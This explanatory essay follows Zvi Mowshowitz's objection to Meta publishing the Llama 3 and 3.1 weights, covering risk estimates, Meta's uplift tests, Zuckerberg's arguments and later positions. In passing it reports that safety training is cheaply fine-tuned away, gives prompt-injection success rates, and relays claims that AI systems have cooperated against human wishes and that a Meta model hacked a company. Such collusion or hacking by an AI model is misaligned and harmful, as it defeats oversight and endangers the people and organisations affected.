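# Zvi Mowshowitz's precedent objection to releasing the Llama 3 and 3.1 weights

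## The Llama 3 releases and why Mowshowitz thought them safe enough

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in April and July 2024. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download, run and alter the models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the models themselves were safe enough, but he still objected to their release. His precedent objection is that releasing a harmless model is a mistake if it entrenches a policy of releasing later, dangerous ones, because a company that makes a habit of publishing its best models may find it hard to stop.

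Mowshowitz was a professional trader, game designer and startup founder before he turned to AI, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is best known for its long weekly digests of AI news. He now publishes five or more long posts a week, and *Pick Your Poison*, a more recent episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, calls him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

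### Open weights, closed models and "open source"

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. The model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The developer then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, a stage called post-training.

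An open-weights release puts a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on the internet for anyone to copy. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through a chat page or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor how they use it and can change or withdraw it.

The difference matters most for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour. Someone with a downloaded copy can fine-tune it for medicine, or for a language Meta neglected, without sending data to another company. They can also train away its refusals. In his post on the July release, *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz relayed a report from Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade that removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B took minutes and cost 50 cents. Ladish pointed out that OpenAI can shut down a customer's malicious fine-tune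 of GPT-4o, but Meta cannot do the same with Llama. Meta also published the base versions, which had never been through post-training and so had no safety training to remove.

The US telecommunications agency NTIA credits open weights with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research, weakening a few large developers' control of the market, and letting people use models without handing over their data. It also says open weights could cause harm in areas including national security, privacy and civil rights, either through deliberate misuse or because nobody is clearly accountable.

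Meta calls Llama "open source", and many people who care about the term object. In ordinary software it means that anyone can read, change and reuse the source code. In *Case-in-Point*, a contributor to the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, listed what Meta would still have to publish: the training code, the code that prepared the data, the addresses of the public data it used and an account of where the rest came from. Meta would also have to change the licence, which shut out the largest technology companies. Mowshowitz likewise calls Meta an open-weights company, and adds that Meta is wise to keep its other secrets. "Open weights" is the more exact term, and the weights are what matter for safety, since they are all a person needs to run or retrain the model.

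### What Meta released in 2024

The first two models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, came out on 18 April. In its announcement, Meta (2024) called them the best open models of their sizes and said it was still training a model with more than 400 billion parameters. Meta released that model on 23 July as Llama 3.1 405B, along with new versions of the 8B and 70B that could take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from about 8,000.

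According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for the previous generation. Pre-training took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as for the largest Llama 2 model. Mowshowitz observed that this amount of computation was similar to that used for frontier models already on the market, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of the time. It was also too small for the model to be covered by SB 1047, a California AI safety bill then under debate.

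Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented the 405B as the first open model to rival the best closed ones, competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The detailed results were more modest. When the Llama Team had people compare answers from pairs of models on about 7,000 prompts, the 405B came out roughly level with an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against the two newer rivals. For example, it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English prompts but trailed it in coding and reasoning. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, placed it in the "GPT-4+ class" based on its benchmark scores. Mowshowitz thought it was a solid model but, for practical purposes, behind both GPT-4o and Claude.

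These disagreements hardly matter for the safety question, because everyone put the model somewhere around GPT-4. Frontier models have become much more capable since then. In Meta's tests, the 405B could not break into a machine with known flaws, while Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes AI systems as very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman.

### The April estimates

Mowshowitz sorts models by generation and calls a model "4-level" if it is roughly as capable as GPT-4. In April, while the 405B was still in training, he assessed the risks of the small models and the large one separately.

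Mowshowitz put the marginal existential risk of releasing the 8B and 70B models at "essentially epsilon", a mathematical term for a negligibly small quantity. He considered their release, on its own, a normal business decision and cared about it only because of what it implied for later decisions.

Mowshowitz put the chance that a 400B release would be directly safe above 99% but below 99.9%, compared with a world in which nobody ever published the weights of a GPT-4-level model. He put it above 99.9% when compared with the open releases he expected from other developers anyway.

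If the chance of no harm is between 99% and 99.9%, the risk of harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the chance is above 99.9%, the risk is less than 1 in 1,000.

Both numbers measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. They differ only because they compare the same model with different alternatives. If the alternative is a world with no open 4-level model, all the harm people do with such models counts as marginal risk from Meta's release. If another company would have published a similar model a few months later, much of that harm would happen whatever Meta decided, so the marginal risk is smaller.

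A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of Meta's contribution to the risk (the symbols are not Mowshowitz's). Let r be the risk from having an open 4-level model in the world, and q the chance that another developer soon publishes one just as useful to a criminal. Meta's decision makes a difference only if nobody else would have released such a model, so its contribution is about (1 − q) × r. With r at 0.5% and q at 90%, that is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Whether Meta's share stays under 1 in 1,000 depends on how likely other companies are to release a similar model. If r were 1%, the top of his range, q would have to exceed 90%, while if r were 0.2%, q would only have to exceed 50%.

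The assumption gained support on 24 July, one day after Llama 3.1 came out, when the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research use.

The calculation treats other developers' choices as fixed, although Meta's example might change them. Mowshowitz knew this, which is why he wrote "direct" safety. Direct risk is harm done with the released model itself, and his nines of safety cover only that. Indirect risk comes through the release's effect on later decisions and later models, and he thought the main dangers of a 400B release were of this kind.

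He also never specified which bad event the percentages referred to. He is very unlikely to have meant human extinction, because even a 1 in 1,000 risk, the low end of his range, would mean eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. He called the direct cost "very low" and the existential part of it especially low. He probably meant serious direct harm of any kind. The percentages are his rough judgement, not the output of a model or data set, and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

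### The July verdict

After the 405B came out, Mowshowitz wrote that it was "for all practical purposes 99%+ to be safe enough" and that he was not worried. He named no baseline this time. Both of his April figures fit within "99%+", so the number is no evidence that he had changed his mind. His wording did change slightly. Being 99% confident that a model is *safe enough* means being 99% confident that its risk is below some tolerable level, which is a weaker claim than a 99% chance of no harm.

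Mowshowitz expected the release's direct effect to be positive, with mundane and fairly minor downsides. People could run a capable model more cheaply or more privately, without depending on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and could fine-tune it into something they fully owned.

Meta's test results supported the same conclusion. Some came from uplift tests, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cyberattack version in which 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the 405B model as well. The model made no significant difference. Practice on the first challenge should have improved performance on the second, which makes the null result a little more convincing, though a test with 62 people could easily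 miss a small effect.

To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, the Llama Team had pairs of people spend six hours planning a fictitious one, some with Llama 3 and some with only the internet. Specialists scored the plans, and the team again found no significant uplift. It also had the 70B and 405B models try to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, in 20 and 23 runs respectively, and neither succeeded.

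Mowshowitz based his verdict on what people had already learned from other 4-level models, because he doubted that the tests would have caught a real danger. GPT-4 had been in public use for more than a year by then, users had regularly bypassed such models' refusals, and no catastrophe had followed. That is decent evidence about Llama 3.1 405B, which was no more capable, but it doesn't cover a model stronger than any the public has already used. Mowshowitz had raised this concern in April about the next generation, Llama 4, saying that releasing it would probably be fine but that he was not confident.

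### The costs he did expect

The everyday harms Mowshowitz listed were spam, phishing and "slop", the cheap machine-made content already filling Facebook. He remarked that much of it would appear on Meta's own platforms. He doubted that the 405B model would add much, since a spammer gains little from a slightly better model that costs far more to run.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers had several models write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, across 250 test cases. They concluded that Llama 3 models could help to scale up moderately convincing campaigns. A language model did most of the grading, and its scores agreed well with those of four human graders on a small sample (a correlation of 0.89). It rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than the 405B. Qwen 2 is an open-weights model from the Chinese company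 Alibaba, so on this evidence a phisher who wanted an open model already had a better one. But the victims were simulated too, so the tests did not measure how well any of these models would have fooled real people.

Ladish was more concerned. Most of the attacks he had seen in the wild used GPT-4, because attackers want the best model they can get. He thought the 405B might be the first open model they would prefer, because it was nearly as good and fine-tuning could remove its refusals. Mowshowitz considered these risks acceptable for this model. He added that if there was a danger, it would be better to discover it while the damage was still limited.

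Help to rival states worried him more. He expected people to use the 405B mainly to build other models, by generating training data with it or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers who are behind gain the most from this. In April he had named China and its companies as the obvious winners of a 400B release, and had noted that foreign firms could ignore the licence terms that Meta could enforce against American ones. In July Mowshowitz predicted that speeding up America's rivals would be the release's largest impact, though he did not think the effect was very big yet. He called the release directly "net good for the world" only if that concern was set aside.

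Astral Codex Ten notes that China has since become the source of the best open-weights models. Chinese developers evidently no longer need Meta's weights to compete. Mowshowitz worried that Llama would help them reach that point, and it is harder to tell how much it did.

This national security worry appears in the same post as the precedent objection, but the two are independent. The worry is about what rivals could do with the 405B itself, so it would apply even if Meta had promised never to publish another model. Mowshowitz fairly clearly gave more weight to the precedent. He would have called the whole release net good, despite the worry about rivals, if Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed to a reasonable policy for future models, even one that drew the line at a higher capability than Mowshowitz would have chosen. He thought Meta lacked a stopping rule, a policy stated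 in advance that names the capability or evidence at which a developer would withhold its weights.

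## Meta's case for open weights and Mowshowitz's answers

Zuckerberg came closer to a stopping rule in April 2024 than he did in July. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, released the same day as the first Llama 3 models, he said that nobody should be dogmatic about how they develop AI. He was strongly inclined towards openness but had not committed Meta to publishing everything it built. He said Meta would withhold a model's weights if the model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible.

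Patel asked what such a change might look like in Llama 4 or 5, and Zuckerberg did not name one. He said that any product can behave badly and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour. He compared this to social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch it.

That approach works poorly for open weights, because Meta can catch harmful posts that pass through its own network but can't see what people do with a downloaded model. Patel raised a related problem with a hypothetical future model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why someone's smallpox sample had failed to grow. If Meta's safeguard is fine-tuning, anyone can fine-tune it away. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try, and called it an issue. He then said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having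 a much stronger AI than anyone else's.

His openness also had a commercial limit. He said he would publish even a model that cost $10 billion, as long as doing so helped Meta. Openness had helped Meta before. When it gave away the designs of its servers and data centres, the industry standardised on them, and the lower prices saved Meta billions. But he said the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product.

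Patel wished that Meta, like other labs, would write down which findings would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said that everyday harms such as fraud needed more attention. In *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, Mowshowitz suspected that he and Zuckerberg might largely agree on which capabilities would make release unwise, but that Zuckerberg didn't expect models to have them. He thought this was all the more reason to spell out the threshold. Zuckerberg had told Patel that harms are too varied to list in advance. Although that rules out a complete list, Meta could still have named a few.

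### Developers and the fear of another Apple

Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" alongside Llama 3.1 in July and dropped his earlier qualifications. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes his central claim that open source will give more people access to AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and help society deploy the technology "more evenly and safely". The unconditional tone dismayed Mowshowitz, though he accepted some of the arguments.

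Mowshowitz objected least to Meta's argument that open weights give developers privacy and control. He did relay a joke from Alyssa Vance about Meta's claim that running the 405B model yourself costs half as much as using GPT-4o. She said the saving was real for anyone with millions of dollars of hardware and a full-time engineering team.

When Mowshowitz posted his reply on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that Meta could deliver most of these benefits without publishing the weights. It could sell cheap access that allowed fine-tuning, work with selected researchers, and promise never to delete a customer's models. Another commenter answered that nobody could rely on the promise, because Meta might close the service, change its chief executive or receive a legal takedown demand, while a local copy would keep working. The first commenter conceded having underestimated the value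 of ownership. Published weights therefore give developers a security that a hosted service can't. But developers would get the same benefit from a dangerous model, so the benefit doesn't by itself justify releasing one.

Zuckerberg also wanted independence for Meta itself. He had complained to Patel that Apple and Google decide what other companies may build for phones, and that Apple had repeatedly refused to let Meta launch features. He did not want a handful of AI companies to have the same power. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* reports industry analysts' view that Meta also had a commercial interest. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta owns no cloud-computing service, so it gains from an open model that other companies will host.

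Mowshowitz thought that the features Apple had blocked were mostly attempts to get around its rules on payments and tracking, but his list of those features came from asking Claude and Llama, so it is weak evidence. He also thought Zuckerberg contradicted himself by saying both that Meta could give Llama away because others would have similarly strong models and that Meta had to build Llama at great cost to avoid getting stuck in someone else's ecosystem.

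A LessWrong commenter rightly called this puzzlement disingenuous. The strong alternatives in 2024 were closed, so publishing Llama gave away little that rivals lacked, while relying on a closed model could have locked Meta into a supplier. These two claims are consistent. The commenter also doubted that Zuckerberg was an open-source zealot, since the operating system of Meta's Quest headsets is not open source.

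Still, Meta could have gained its independence by building Llama and keeping it private. Publishing the weights brings in outside developers, whose tools and improvements then fit Meta's model rather than a competitor's. That is a good business reason to release a competitive model, but it is irrelevant to whether a more capable one would be safe to release.

### Linux and outside scrutiny

Linux is a free operating system whose source code anyone can read and change, and it runs much of the internet. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop as Linux had, with open models becoming the standard. He admitted that he had predicted this too early once before, and Mowshowitz expected him to be wrong again.

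Zuckerberg also used the comparison to argue that open models would be safer. When anyone can inspect a program, more people look for its flaws, and a fix can reach every bank and hospital that uses it. He expected open models to improve in the same way.

Mowshowitz replied that Linux users protect other people by protecting themselves. A company with a security hole in its servers is usually the first victim, so it wants the fix, and it normally survives to install it. He expected neither condition to hold for much more capable AI. Someone who strips a model's refusals to commit fraud is not the one in danger and has no reason to download a safer version. The contrast is slightly overstated, because criminals do use neglected computers to attack third parties. But the owner of such a computer gains nothing from the hole, whereas some people want a model because it lacks safeguards.

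In the letter, Zuckerberg distinguished intentional from unintentional harm and argued that openness reduces unintentional harm because outsiders can study the system. Mowshowitz agreed that scrutiny was an advantage overall but did not think it was the only consideration. Similarly, the researcher Andrew Critch had eagerly awaited Llama 3.1 and praised its release, but warned that publishing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible.

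Mowshowitz also thought the division between unintentional and intentional harm left out harm that comes from everyone following their own incentives. For example, a firm might let an AI agent approve its contracts because human review is slow. Its competitors would have to do the same or lose business, and after a few years no firm could put people back in charge without falling behind, even though no one made a mistake or meant any harm. Mowshowitz allowed that one could call this intentional because the firms knowingly traded safety for reward, but by that standard nearly every company and government intends harm.

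Firms that use closed models face the same pressure, but a government could later order a few providers to change those models. To control copies of open models that people already hold, it might have to monitor every computer.

Mowshowitz complained that Zuckerberg never mentioned catastrophic risk. That was slightly unfair, since Zuckerberg's letter does refer to fears of AI that replicates itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. But Zuckerberg treated those fears as a form of unintentional harm and offered the same answer of transparency and scrutiny.

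### Widely held AI as a check on bad actors

Zuckerberg argued that defenders' greater resources would counter individuals and small groups who intend harm. If everyone has similar models, a government or a large company can run far more of them than a criminal can. He argued that Meta already protects its social networks this way, by deploying AI on a large scale. He had told Patel that a hacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one.

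Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from the same example. He argued that Meta holds off spammers because its tools are better than theirs, and that publishing the best tools gives that advantage away. He saw no reason to assume that extra computing power would make up for the loss. He had also pointed out in April that the attacker chooses the time and method, so a defender with an equally good AI is safe only if recognising an attack is easier than devising one.

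Zuckerberg's argument has some force in software, because a defender with more computing power can find and fix holes in its own code before anyone attacks. It is much weaker for biological weapons. More computing power might help scientists design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. When Patel asked about this case, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that everything works like software security. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training, and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk.

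In the letter, Zuckerberg also proposed a baseline of whether a model makes more harm possible than the information people can quickly find through Google. Judging by Meta's uplift tests, Llama 3.1 probably passed, but later frontier models may not. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Zuckerberg's baseline is sensible, and if he applied it consistently, it could become a reason to withhold a model.

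### Whether China would steal the models anyway

Zuckerberg responded to worries about China by arguing that its spies would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would keep the technology from American start-ups and universities but not from Beijing. Mowshowitz agreed that security at the AI companies was "woefully inadequate", but concluded that they should improve it.

Lennart Heim, an AI and computing policy researcher, thought that releasing the 405B was beneficial but rejected this argument for it. He argued that a thief would keep a stolen model hidden to exploit it, while a public release gives it to everyone, including criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen it. Heim also thought weights were easier to guard than code or research ideas because they are large. At two bytes per weight, the 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a company can more easily notice someone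 copying it.

Even if China were certain to steal every model, publishing the weights would still add risk from everyone else. Mowshowitz also argued that if no one can keep a model secret, whatever a company builds will end up in the wrong hands, so the time to stop a dangerous model is before anyone trains it. He found it odd that Zuckerberg treated theft as inevitable but did not draw this conclusion.

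Zuckerberg also claimed that openness would keep America ahead. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense", since nobody maintains Linux to give America a lead in operating systems. The LessWrong commenter who had defended the platform argument defended this claim too, arguing that American developers might gain more than Chinese ones from an open system, even if both gained. This argument is coherent, but it depends on who makes better use of the models, and neither side offered evidence.

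In much of his letter, Zuckerberg assumed a choice between a world with open models and a world without them. Mowshowitz said he was not proposing that choice. He had no objection to the 70B model, and wanted either a limit on how capable open models could be at a given time or a requirement that they meet ordinary safety rules. Most of Zuckerberg's arguments count against a ban on open models but have much less force against a capability limit.

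### The 2026 essay

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) read this change as a possible retreat. Zuckerberg set out his philosophy more fully in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

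Zuckerberg still makes several of his 2024 arguments. He holds that open software is more secure because more people can find and repair its flaws, that America will lead by distributing its systems widely, and that defenders will have more computing power. He now adds that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models too, which partly answers Mowshowitz's objection about equal tools but also implies that equal access may not be enough. Mowshowitz replies in *AI #181* (2026) that Zuckerberg wants better models for defenders while demanding the same models for everyone. Zuckerberg no longer makes the claim about Chinese theft. He says instead that competitors copy innovations within months, and he supports export controls on chips.

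The largest addition is the theory that AI safety comes from a balance of power. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of the phrase. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and control of AI itself. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so he wants many AI agents that serve different people and check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

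This is a serious argument against monopoly, but it doesn't require open weights. Meta could give billions of people access to an agent that runs on Meta's computers, and most of the essay describes that plan. Zuckerberg promises only to resume releasing "some" open models. Advocates of openness can fairly object that a hosted service leaves Meta with power over its users, but it also lets Meta correct a mistake.

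Mowshowitz argues that the proposed balance of power would lead people to lose control. If everyone has an equally capable agent, those who let their agents act freely will beat those who keep checking them, so people will hand over more and more decisions. He thinks this would happen even if every agent served its owner faithfully and nobody misused one. He also quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who asks why a balance of power would help if the AI systems cooperate against human wishes, as several labs have already seen. Zuckerberg's theory depends on the agents staying rivals, and he gives little reason to expect that they will.

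He acknowledges that an AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power, and so outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to keep the large majority of computing power working on people's own goals. By his own figure, a majority would not be enough if only one system had the hundredfold gain, because that system would outweigh the rest of the world with about 1% of the computing power (1% × 100 is slightly more than the remaining 99%). His remedy works only if several competitors make similar gains at about the same time, which he mentions as a possibility but can't guarantee.

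On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg asks for humility because there are few precedents. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting later works for a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already copied. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, similarly objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic.

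Zuckerberg's priorities have changed little since he spoke to Patel. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he was more worried about centralisation than about the specific risks that others discuss. His position on governance has changed somewhat. Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg also proposes that labs give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. Mowshowitz likes that idea and points out that officials could also use the early access to stop a dangerous project.

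Patel had asked in 2024 for a written threshold. The essay describes a procedure for approving a threshold, but Zuckerberg doesn't name any capability or test result that would lead Meta to withhold a model's weights.

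## The precedent argument, premise by premise

The missing threshold is central to the objection, because Mowshowitz would have called the whole release good on balance if Zuckerberg had committed to a reasonable one. That commitment would have changed only Meta's stated plan for later models, leaving the weights and the tests the same.

Mowshowitz did not number his premises, but his argument has five steps:

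1. Llama 3.1 405B is safe enough to release.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove a model's safeguards.
3. If Meta keeps publishing ever more capable models, one of them will eventually be catastrophically dangerous.
4. Meta's tests would probably miss the danger, and its decision to release does not depend on them anyway.
5. Releasing the 405B now, while insisting that openness is always right, makes it harder to stop later.

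Mowshowitz concluded that Meta's policy was dangerous, but he did not say that Meta should have withheld the 405B. He wrote that he was "fine with this release" and that "the principle and precedent for the future" were at stake. One can also use his premises to argue that the release was a mistake because the precedent would do more harm than the model would do good, but this stronger conclusion requires some estimate of both.

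### Neighbouring arguments

Mowshowitz accepted the release of the 70B, so he was not calling for a ban on open models. In April, though, he had worried about what even the small models implied for later decisions. The two views are consistent if the precedent that worried him was a company publishing its best model. The 70B was well behind the frontier and would have fallen under almost any capability limit, so releasing it did not commit Meta to releasing something stronger. He still holds this position in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), where he writes that it is consistent to expect AI to become enormously capable and to favour open weights up to some threshold.

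Meta had already announced its later steps, so Mowshowitz had less to predict than someone making a bare slippery-slope argument, which doesn't explain why one step will lead to another. In Meta's July letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year and wanted open source to become the industry standard. Mowshowitz claimed only that the release and the letter would make it harder for Meta to change course, a much weaker claim than that Meta would never do so.

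The argument also needs more than the fact that released weights can't be recalled. That fact makes mistakes more serious, so it is a good reason to test each model carefully before publishing it. But it doesn't count against releasing a model that really is safe, unless the release also affects later decisions. Although Meta can't recall the weights, it can in principle reverse its release policy by withholding its next model, so the argument depends on how difficult that becomes in practice.

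### Weights that nobody can recall

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but he points out that an open-weights model, unlike a closed one, cannot have a kill switch, and that the bill in effect exempts such models.

Irreversibility also makes it harder to know that a model is safe enough, because people can improve it after its release. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, and training the 405B on them was a very cheap way to make it reason at length before answering. This option did not exist when Meta released the model. It hardly mattered in this case, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that was much cheaper to run.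 But a developer who publishes weights has to judge what people will be able to do with them years later, using techniques nobody has invented yet.

### When open models become dangerous

Mowshowitz's claim that Meta would eventually publish a catastrophic model assumes that AI keeps improving and that Meta keeps publishing its models. Zuckerberg expected energy shortages to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz suspected that many supporters of open weights don't expect AI to become much more than a tool.

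The claim has no date, but Mowshowitz had a rough one in mind. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, he said Llama 4 was the model he would worry about. That was too early. In *AI #176 Part 2*, from July 2026, he admits that open models have passed the level at which he and many others expected expensive real-world harm, and that many of the feared threats proved mostly harmless. He gives supporters of open weights credit for this, and says some of their opponents called for limits far too soon.

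He also concedes that open models did help foreign competitors but that, in hindsight, this was not reason enough to restrict them. That help had been his main direct worry about the 405B, so his case against releasing it now depends more on the precedent.

Mowshowitz now thinks serious risk begins "somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Mythos". Both are Anthropic models, and Mythos is known for its hacking ability. He expects open models to match Mythos within about a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry also expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

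A sceptic can fairly object that a threshold is hard to test if it moves each time models reach it. If governments had capped open models at the level that worried Mowshowitz in 2023, people would have lost the use of many models that turned out to be harmless. But his new threshold is more specific and much closer, so events could soon prove him wrong again.

Even then, the result might be hard to interpret, because the damage depends on defences as well as on the model. Mowshowitz thinks that when open models reach this level, people will realistically either fix enough security holes in time or live with the consequences, and he expects a mixture of the two. If companies repair their software quickly, an open model as capable as Mythos may do limited harm, while the same model released a year earlier might have done a great deal.

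### What Meta's tests could detect

Meta's uplift tests found that Llama 3 gave people no significant help with hacking or with planning chemical and biological attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the chemical and biological study used two-person teams, some with no formal training and others with moderate skills. The teams with Llama 3 could also use it to search the web, consult scientific papers and run code. Specialists scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found the same result when it looked separately at the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon.

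Mowshowitz objected that the tests were informative only if the participants had a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, since that is the version a criminal would use. If a model refuses to answer dangerous questions, a test will find no uplift even if the model has the relevant knowledge. He did not know which version Meta had used. Even a test of an unrestricted version would only have partly satisfied him, because people can also fine-tune a published model and build "scaffolding" around it, meaning software that gives it tools and helps it carry out long tasks. Meta had partly addressed this by providing search and code tools, but outsiders have much longer than six hours to find better ones.

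The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* makes the same criticism. The Center saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether the model, with its guardrails removed, could help people develop biological weapons. It described Meta's work as a closed-source safety test of an open-source system.

Other tests measured how the models behave with their restrictions in place. Meta found that the 405B complied with requests to run malicious code 10.4% of the time under certain prompts, compared with 3.8% for the 70B, and that 21.7% of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page) succeeded. These figures are useful to a company that wants to keep Llama well behaved in a product, but they are little help in judging what someone could do with a copy after deliberately removing its restrictions.

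Jeffrey Ladish warned that users could easily remove the safety training. Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, defended the company's testing in reply, saying that Meta had published its security tests and a paper on the results alongside the model. It had also released three guardrail tools. Publishing the tests is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, and it lets outsiders repeat them on an altered model. But they can do so only after the release, when a bad result comes too late to prevent it. The guardrails are also optional, so they protect only the users who choose them. In the exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Saxe does not say whether the participants in the uplift tests had a version without safeguards.

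Mowshowitz also believed that the test results had little influence on Meta's decision. He saw "no strong causal link" between the evidence that Llama 3.1 was safe and the choice to publish it, and he expected Meta to continue until someone stopped it. This is harder to establish than his criticism of the test design, because Meta ran tests, found nothing alarming and released the model, as a careful company would have done. Only a bad result would have shown whether Meta was willing to hold the model back. Mowshowitz relied on Zuckerberg's letter and interviews, in which Zuckerberg named no result that would have stopped the release. A written threshold would have helped here too, because outsiders could have checked the results against it.

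After the April release, a LessWrong reader suggested a compromise in which developers would have to offer a model through a hosted service for a few months and could publish the weights only if nothing went wrong. The reply was that this would be better than nothing, but that a trial with the safeguards on wouldn't show whether the weights were safe to publish.

### How a harmless release could make it harder to stop

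In July, Mowshowitz feared that if AI became dangerous, openness would lead companies to publish models they could never take back and would put more pressure on everyone else to proceed even when it was unsafe. He had already predicted some of this pressure in April, when he thought OpenAI and others would do everything they could to stay ahead of Meta, perhaps at the expense of safety checks. He added that such effects matter only to the extent that Meta's release changes what would have happened anyway.

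Meta could not have prevented this racing by announcing a stopping rule, because its rivals would still have had to compete with a free model. Mowshowitz would have approved of the release if Meta had announced such a rule, so he presumably considered the precedent more harmful than the racing.

Zuckerberg's rhetoric matters for the same reason. He could have withheld a dangerous model after his April interview without contradicting himself, but after the July letter he would have had to explain why a policy he had called safer for everyone was no longer safe. Outside developers who had built their businesses on Llama could also have accused him of breaking his word.

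Mowshowitz suggested a more hopeful reading, that Zuckerberg's letter was hype. A company that has just decided to publish a model has little reason to express doubts about openness, and it can take a different position if it later withholds one. But if Zuckerberg's words meant so little, a promise to stop at some threshold might have meant little too. The stopping rule Mowshowitz wanted would have been valuable only if Meta felt some obligation to keep it or others could hold Meta to it.

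### Ball, Critch and the value of cheap experiments

The policy writer Dean Ball defended the release in *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"* (2024). He had often criticised laws that he thought would harm open models, but admitted that he relied on Claude and did not regularly use open models himself. He pointed out that people in AI safety had recently called models like the 405B a major danger, and asked whether anyone really thought its publication made the world more dangerous.

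One reader, who claimed to evaluate models for the federal government, said that even Llama 2 was dangerous but that publishing the reasons would help attackers. Ball found it hard to believe that Llama 2 had a hidden dangerous ability when millions of people had already experimented with it. Mowshowitz later admitted that open models had done less harm than he expected, which supports Ball on this point.

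But Mowshowitz had agreed all along that the 405B was safe enough, so Ball's question does not address the worry about precedent. Ball's deeper disagreement was about where AI was heading. He thought many people in AI safety imagined a single, almost godlike system, while he expected a technology that many people would own and adapt. In his reply to another reader, he described a future in which models become a commodity and competitors catch up easily, so that restrictions do more harm than good. If he was right, open models might never become dangerous enough for the precedent to lead to a catastrophe.

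Ball has since changed, or at least qualified, his view of the commodity theory. In a 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball writes that investors who expected frontier models to become interchangeable have been "wildly wrong for three years", though he allows that it may happen eventually. He also criticises supporters of open weights for ignoring governments' security concerns. His newer view weakens one of the reasons he gave in 2024 for being relaxed about open models, though it doesn't make him an opponent of them.

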